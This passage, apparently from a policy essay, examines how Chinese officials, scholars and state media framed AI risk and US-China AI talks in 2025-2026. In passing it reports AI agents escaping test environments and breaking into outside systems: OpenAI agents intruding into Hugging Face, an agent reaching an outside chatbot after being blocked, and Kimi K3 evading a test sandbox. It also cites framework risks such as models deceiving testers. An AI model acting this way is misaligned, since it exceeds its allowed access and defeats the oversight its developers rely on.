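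Zheng is just as critical of Americans who dismiss the warnings, such as Donald Trump and the technology adviser David Sacks. Zheng argues that calling every warning from the laboratories hype plays down what the models have already done and delays precautions. Zheng's view on whether the danger is real is closer to Anthropic's than to the White House's.

### Two papers from Tsinghua

Two researchers at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) also worry about AI and, to varying degrees, complain about Washington. Their papers appear in the same June 2026 collection by Xiao and colleagues as Lu Chuanying's comparison of the two countries' paths to AGI. Since October 2019, the center has held 14 rounds of talks on AI and security with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. Diplomats call such meetings "Track II" because the participants are scholars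 and former officials who cannot commit their governments.

Xiao Qian, the center's deputy director, writes that the language of "winning the AI race" dominates many American policy discussions, and that Washington increasingly presents export controls and investment restrictions as matters of national security. Xiao grants that no major power wants to fall behind, but argues that if governments treat every AI advance as one side's gain and the other's loss, safety cooperation becomes politically difficult just when they need it most.

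Xiao is particularly worried about misunderstanding between governments. As AI systems become more autonomous and harder to understand, a government may be unable to tell a malfunction from an attack. If an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power grid, Chinese investigators might find much the same traces as if the American government had sent it, and they would have to decide quickly how to respond. Xiao also fears that AI will make it easier for small groups to misuse biology, and reports that Chinese and American experts have been discussing loss of control in their Track II meetings.

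Xiao asks only Washington to change its mindset. The paper does not discuss how little Chinese laboratories disclose about safety, which Anthropic had pointed out in May. In September, Xiao was among the experts who questioned Anthropic's commercial motives in Global Times. That criticism is compatible with Xiao's position in the paper, because it concerns a company's interests rather than the technology.

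Sun Chenghao, a fellow at the same center, does not criticize American talk of a race. Sun lists technical risks that both countries face, starting with loss of control over advanced AI, followed by models that are hard to interpret and models that invent facts. Sun hopes that focusing on such risks could turn the two countries from "technological competitors" into "co-risk bearers". Sun expects less from nuclear talks, because neither side will soon reveal much about its weapons, and considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic.

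Sun thus places loss of control among the easier subjects, where the two governments have considerable room to cooperate. This may be too hopeful, because each side would have to reveal something about what its best models can do in order to compare notes on how a model deceives its testers or escapes from a test. Both governments now treat that information as a matter of national security.

### Loss of control in official documents

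Chinese regulators wrote about AI escaping human control before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended an AGI Manhattan Project. AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters explainer, traces the idea to a September 2024 safety framework, which experts drew up under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The experts could not rule out that a future AI might obtain resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. Two months later, the commission proposed a race to AGI without mentioning any such danger.

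The second version, published in September 2025, describes a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence that comes before the AI seeks power, which is close to the American idea of an intelligence explosion. It also adds a principle of preventing loss of control, which an expert explained on the regulator's website was meant to guard against threats to human survival and development. This version appeared a year before Amodei's essay, so Chinese officials did not take up the subject just to answer him.

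A third version followed in September 2026. As Zheng summarizes it, the risks now include models that acquire resources without permission, get around safeguards, deceive the people testing them or break out of isolation. Self-awareness is hard to test for, but evaluators can look for all of these behaviors. OpenAI's agents had shown some of them that summer. The new framework also grades risks by a system's capability, what people use it for and how widely they use it, and it allows low-risk experiments.

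The frameworks are guidance rather than law, but regulators have begun to make more specific demands. Joint guidelines issued in May 2026 cover AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. According to AsiaOne, developers must improve their ability to detect, interrupt and recover from improper behavior, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. Beijing has not proposed the permanent outside monitors that Amodei wants inside AI companies, although its standards let developers commission safety assessments from third parties. Chinese models also pose a danger. In August, Moonshot's open model Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

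Such rules are better evidence of sincere concern than speeches, because Chinese companies must pay to comply with them. How much they pay depends on enforcement, however, and a government worried about public order has other reasons to want control over AI agents.

### Blaming Washington for too little caution

Chinese commentators have also used the danger of AI to criticize the United States in a way that contradicts the claim that American safety talk is insincere. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the website of the party journal *Qiushi* published *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who will take the blame for AI possibly getting out of control?"), under the byline Zhong Yan (2026). Zhong compares the agents to an exam candidate who climbs out of the room and searches the teacher's desk for the answers. Zhong writes that the agents meant no harm, but that an AI single-mindedly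 pursuing a goal can combine hundreds of harmless-looking steps into something its designers never imagined.

Zhong quotes the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will get completely out of control, gives the AI researcher Yann LeCun's reasons for doubting such fears, and sides with those who think the risk is real. Zhong then faults the United States for leaving AI to the market and paying too little attention to safety, and presents the incident as proof. Two months later, Global Times accused Americans of talking about safety in order to hold China back. Zhong could hardly make that charge against the country as a whole while arguing that it neglects safety.

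Science and Technology Daily, the state newspaper that had condemned Anthropic's May policy paper, was even-handed by the autumn. On 1 October it published *失控事件频发，AI发展需要减速吗* by its reporter Hu Dingkun (2026), which asks whether AI development should slow down after repeated loss-of-control incidents. The article begins with an agent that OpenAI was training on 20 September. The agent had been told to find the author of a blog post, and when search engines blocked it, it found a hole in its test environment and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised the alarm within 12 minutes, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the training job.

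Hu Dingkun reports on Americans who do and do not want a slowdown, and concludes that neglecting safety and worrying about it too much are both unwise. In the article, only Americans suspect that the warnings serve an ulterior purpose. The AI researcher Andrew Ng, for instance, accuses the industry of stoking fear to attract attention and influence regulation. Hu does not suggest that the warnings are meant to contain China.

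### The state security minister's six risks

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, combined concern and accusation in an article in the magazine *China Cyberspace* (中国网信), published on 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay. Caixin, a Chinese business news outlet, describes the article's aim as carrying out the national security plans in China's new five-year plan. An article this long was probably in preparation before Amodei published, so the timing does not show that it was a reply.

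The financial site JRJ summarizes the six risks that Chen lists:

| Risk | Chen's main example |
|---|---|
| Political security | Hostile forces use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumors |
| Cyberattacks | Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber make it much easier to find and exploit software flaws |
| Espionage and leaks | Chinese users enter sensitive information into foreign AI products |
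| Technological monopoly | "Relevant countries" restrict others in the name of national security |
| Social governance | Opaque algorithms worsen bias, and nobody knows who is responsible for automated decisions |
| Warfare | Whoever has the best algorithms for sensing, judging and striking gains the initiative |

Under the fourth risk, Chen accuses these countries of using blacklists, technology controls, industry standards and closed models "in the name of" national security to stop others from catching up. The phrase implies that national security is a pretext, which puts Chen close to the claim that American safety talk is insincere. However, he does not accuse Americans of inventing the danger that AI will escape human control.

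The second risk is also hard to reconcile with the idea that American companies exaggerate. Chen calls the two American models a grave danger to China's critical infrastructure. He would have little reason to be alarmed if he regarded American laboratories' reports about their models as marketing.

Chen mostly fears AI in foreign or hostile hands. This mirrors the American fear of AI in Chinese hands that the *People's Daily* editor Ding Gang had mocked in 2025. None of Chen's six headings is loss of control. Thorbecke (2026), in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*, points out that he does not mention human extinction and puts social stability first. Chen's article is therefore good evidence that a powerful official believes AI is dangerous, but weak evidence that he shares Amodei's worst fear.

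### The *Qiushi* essay on human survival

*Qiushi* printed a much starker warning on 16 November 2026. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), Qing Yuan (2026) writes that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect and even threaten human survival.

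Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, considers this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). The outlet is the main novelty, because the expert on the regulator's website had written about human survival a year earlier.

There are reasons not to read too much into the warning. Qing Yuan's byline has no title or institution, so the essay ranks below an article by a leader, and some readers take it as the journal's own view. The phrase for "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. The warning is one sentence in a long essay that also covers deepfakes, cyberattacks on water and power systems, autonomous weapons and the shortage of computing power in poor countries. But the editors evidently did not consider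 the sentence a mistake, since *Qiushi*'s website reran the part containing it on 27 November.

Qing Yuan's essay complains that "certain countries" (个别国家) stretch the idea of security too far, use AI as a political tool, repeatedly impose export controls and form exclusive clubs that bypass the United Nations. The United States is plainly the main target, but Qing Yuan does not name it, accuse it of seeking dominance or suggest that anyone's warnings about AI are false. The Commerce Ministry had made the same careful complaint about chip controls in 2024. The complaint allows for genuine security concerns, and Qing Yuan describes several just before making it.

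Qing Yuan argues that the controls widen the gap between rich and poor countries and destroy trust between the major powers, which then cannot cooperate on military AI or assess risks together. On this account, the controls make everyone less safe, including the country that imposes them. This is a different claim about their effects from the claim that they preserve an American lead. The objection is useful to a critic because it doesn't require proof of bad faith.

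The proposed remedies are mild compared with the danger. Qing Yuan wants countries to begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and does not call for slowing AI down. Qing Yuan argues that rival camps cannot agree on everything soon and must first build trust. But this is a slow way to begin if the leading models are already slipping out of human control.

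### What the suspicion was used to support

Beijing warned about AI while dismissing American calls to slow it down, Rao (2026) reported on 14 September in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*. Distrust of American motives gave Chinese critics one reason to reject Amodei's terms, because he wanted both a slowdown and tighter chip controls, but they had other reasons too. Zhong had written in July that the answer to the risks was "by no means" (决不是) to refuse to develop AI, and had criticized the European Union for regulating so strictly that it held back innovation. Zheng opposed a general pause, arguing that a few incidents under test conditions do not prove that AI is out of control everywhere. Both could have opposed a slowdown on these grounds even if the American proposals had been disinterested.

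Jacquesthibs reports that Chinese companies are moving toward the development that alarmed Amodei. The AI company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Jacquesthibs has the impression that these companies are coming to believe in AGI but do not yet take superintelligence as seriously. If so, some Chinese resistance to slowing down reflects a different estimate of the danger and has little to do with American motives.

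The suspicion also supports technological self-reliance. Chen's warning about leaks gives Chinese users a reason to avoid American AI products, and his complaint about monopoly gives the government a reason to develop its own technology. Chinese developers also had a practical argument. AsiaOne reports that in July Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.AI, to analyze the intrusion by OpenAI's agents because more tightly restricted American models were less useful for the job. Export controls alone would push a country toward self-reliance, since a company that cannot buy foreign chips needs domestic ones, whatever it thinks the controls are for.

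China also set up its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, in Shanghai in 2026. Qing Yuan presents it as a response to the wishes of developing countries and names it beside the United Nations as a place to agree on rules. The essay contrasts this approach with the exclusive clubs of "certain countries". Citing the World Bank, it says that a few developed countries have 87 percent of large AI models, 86 percent of AI start-ups and 91 percent of the industry's venture capital, and argues that other countries have little say over the rules.

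Those figures are a good reason to include poorer countries, but they do not describe China's own position, because its best models trail the American ones by months. An organization that began in Shanghai also gives China more influence over the rules. China's appeals to developing countries may still be sincere, just as Anthropic's warnings may be true even though it has interests of its own. Premier Li Qiang proposed the organization in July 2025, so the September dispute cannot have prompted it.

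### The talks with Washington

The two governments had meanwhile been talking about AI, with interruptions, for more than two years.

| Date | Occasion | Outcome on AI |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Officials meet in Geneva | First government talks on AI risks and global rules |
| November 2024 | Joe Biden and Xi Jinping meet | Agreement that humans should always control nuclear weapons |
| Autumn 2025 | Trump and Xi meet in Busan | Both sides say they will continue to cooperate on AI |
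| May 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Beijing | Agreement to launch a government dialogue on AI |
| September 2026 | Trade talks, then Xi's state visit to Washington | A first exchange on AI, a commitment to another in November and a channel for AI incidents |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | Talk of "joint guardrails" and of human involvement in military decisions |

The November 2024 agreement came three days before the American commission recommended a race to AGI. The agreement covers only one use of AI, but a mistake there would be catastrophic. Sun would like Britain, France and Russia to adopt the same principle, and suggests extending it later to other strategic weapons.

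Expectations were low before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. Samm Sacks, an American specialist on Chinese technology policy, told the Associated Press that the presidents only needed to "create political space by acknowledging AI poses risks to both countries" (*A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation*, ABC News, 2026). The day after the Foreign Ministry complained of "fear-mongering", Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, said at a security conference in Beijing that there was a growing need for cooperation on AI.

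The Commerce Ministry, whose officials took part in the talks, accused the United States that month of wanting to monopolize the AI industry. On 24 September its spokesperson announced that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI within their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials had already met in Geneva in 2024, outside these consultations. Putting AI on the trade agenda gives it regular meetings and senior negotiators, but either side may be tempted to trade concessions on safety for concessions on tariffs.

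After the state visit, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two countries would establish a communication channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November. The White House announced almost the same thing but called the subject "Super Intelligence", which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains is Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House was therefore referring to AI in general, although a reader who knew Aschenbrenner's essay could easily think it meant only superintelligence in the usual sense.

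The channel addresses the misunderstanding Xiao worries about. If an American agent broke into a Chinese system by accident, Washington could tell Beijing so before anyone retaliated. But the announcements do not define an incident or oblige either government to report one, and a government that suspected an attack would still have to decide whether to believe the explanation. Xiao had called in June for better communication about AI incidents, and American experts at the Center for American Progress had proposed a hotline. It is unclear who, if anyone, persuaded the negotiators.

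By 29 September a Chinese spokesperson had confirmed that Beijing was willing to continue the exchanges (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported on 11 November that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had rejected a pause in September, said the dialogue was under way. Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. The next day Trump said they had agreed to do "some joint guardrails", and Bessent said they wanted humans to stay involved in military decisions. According to jacquesthibs, China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail.

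The two governments have agreed to talk, to warn each other and to keep humans involved in some military decisions, but neither has accepted a limit on how fast its companies develop AI. Chinese suspicion did not prevent the talks, and there is no public evidence that it changed their outcome.

### Whether Beijing's accusations are tactical

Americans can accuse China of the same thing. The commission did something similar in 2024 when it called Beijing's part in the international safety talks "surface-level". One interpretation is that Chinese officials accuse Washington of hegemony as a tactic to win over developing countries, discredit the chip controls and gain more concessions in return for their cooperation.

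Some of the evidence fits. The Foreign Ministry was milder in September, shortly before Xi's visit, than it had been about the Pentagon in 2024. An essay by Qing Yuan, published three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, did not name the United States. Some of the phrasing is also formulaic. Zhong in July and Qing Yuan in November used the same Chinese sentence, which rejects stretching the concept of national security and putting one country's security above others'. An author who repeats an official formula may believe it, but the repetition is weak evidence of the author's own judgment.

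If both harsh and mild words count as bargaining tactics, nothing Beijing says could count against the tactical reading. The Global Times article has the same weakness, since it described both calls for a slowdown and refusals of one as containment of China. A complaint can also be both sincere and tactical. The export controls do restrict Chinese companies, and a minister might resent that while knowing that complaining will help in negotiations.

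China's concern about AI may be sincere even if the accusations are tactical. Chinese regulators described loss of control in September 2024, two years before Amodei's essay, and have since told Chinese developers to guard against it. Xiao proposes joint discussions on how to evaluate advanced models, and the two governments could test each other if Beijing asked for these talks and Washington accepted.
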